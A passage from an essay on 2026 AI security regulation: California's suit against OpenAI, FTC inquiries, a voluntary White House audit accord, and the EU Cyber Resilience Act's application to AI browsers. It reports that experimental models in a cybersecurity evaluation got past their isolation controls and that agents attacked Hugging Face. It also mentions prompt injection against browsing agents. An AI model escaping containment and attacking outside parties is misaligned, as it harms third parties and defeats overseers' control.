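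The same argument explains little about plugins. More than ten years before they launched, the OAuth standard described how to prevent the installation flaw that Salt Labs found in ChatGPT. OpenAI's haste explains a flaw like this better than any limit on what reviewers could have known. It also explains why OpenAI's review approved several new plugins that appeared to break its own rules.

### Lawsuits, auditors and reporting duties in 2026

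In 2026, governments began to change what AI companies risk by acting carelessly. Most of the new pressure concerns AI models or applies after something goes wrong, so little of it requires companies to have interfaces reviewed before release.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over an incident in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the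 Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models before release in a flawed environment, without safeguards that it adds to its public products. A company could lose such a case over its testing even if it later launched a well-reviewed interface. The suit could still affect interfaces indirectly, because if courts make AI companies pay for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, the vendor's share of the harm, $s$, goes up. But a lawsuit takes years, and the harm in this case was unusually easy to trace to one company.

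The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has also opened inquiries into AI companies. It enforces a law against unfair and deceptive practices, so it could act against a company that exaggerated an agent's security. The FTC doesn't approve software before release, but its settlements have sometimes required companies to undergo regular outside assessments for years, and such an order could cover a later launch.

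The White House has gone further towards regular audits, but its accord is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, with no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026) added in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews have dates in January. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House is considering binding rules.

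These auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of models, so they could miss the danger in a new interface unless they also test what the model connects to. Perplexity, the Agentic AI Foundation and the people who run ClawHub are not among the signatories. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria.

Outsiders may not learn much from the government's checks either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that the public could oversee the government's role. Buyers would have the same difficulty with a private audit as they had with Comet's.

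The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four with a general duty that applies before release, and that duty isn't in force yet. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This should shorten the time between an attack and a fix, but it applies only after the product is on sale.

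Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks before selling it and ship it without known exploitable flaws. The Act lists browsers among its "important" products, whose makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply approved standards. An AI browser like Comet would probably fall under this rule. A specification such as MCP isn't a product in the same sense, but commercial software built on it may be. Regulators will have to decide what "without known exploitable flaws" means for browsing agents, since all the companies that make them know about prompt injection but can't rule it out.
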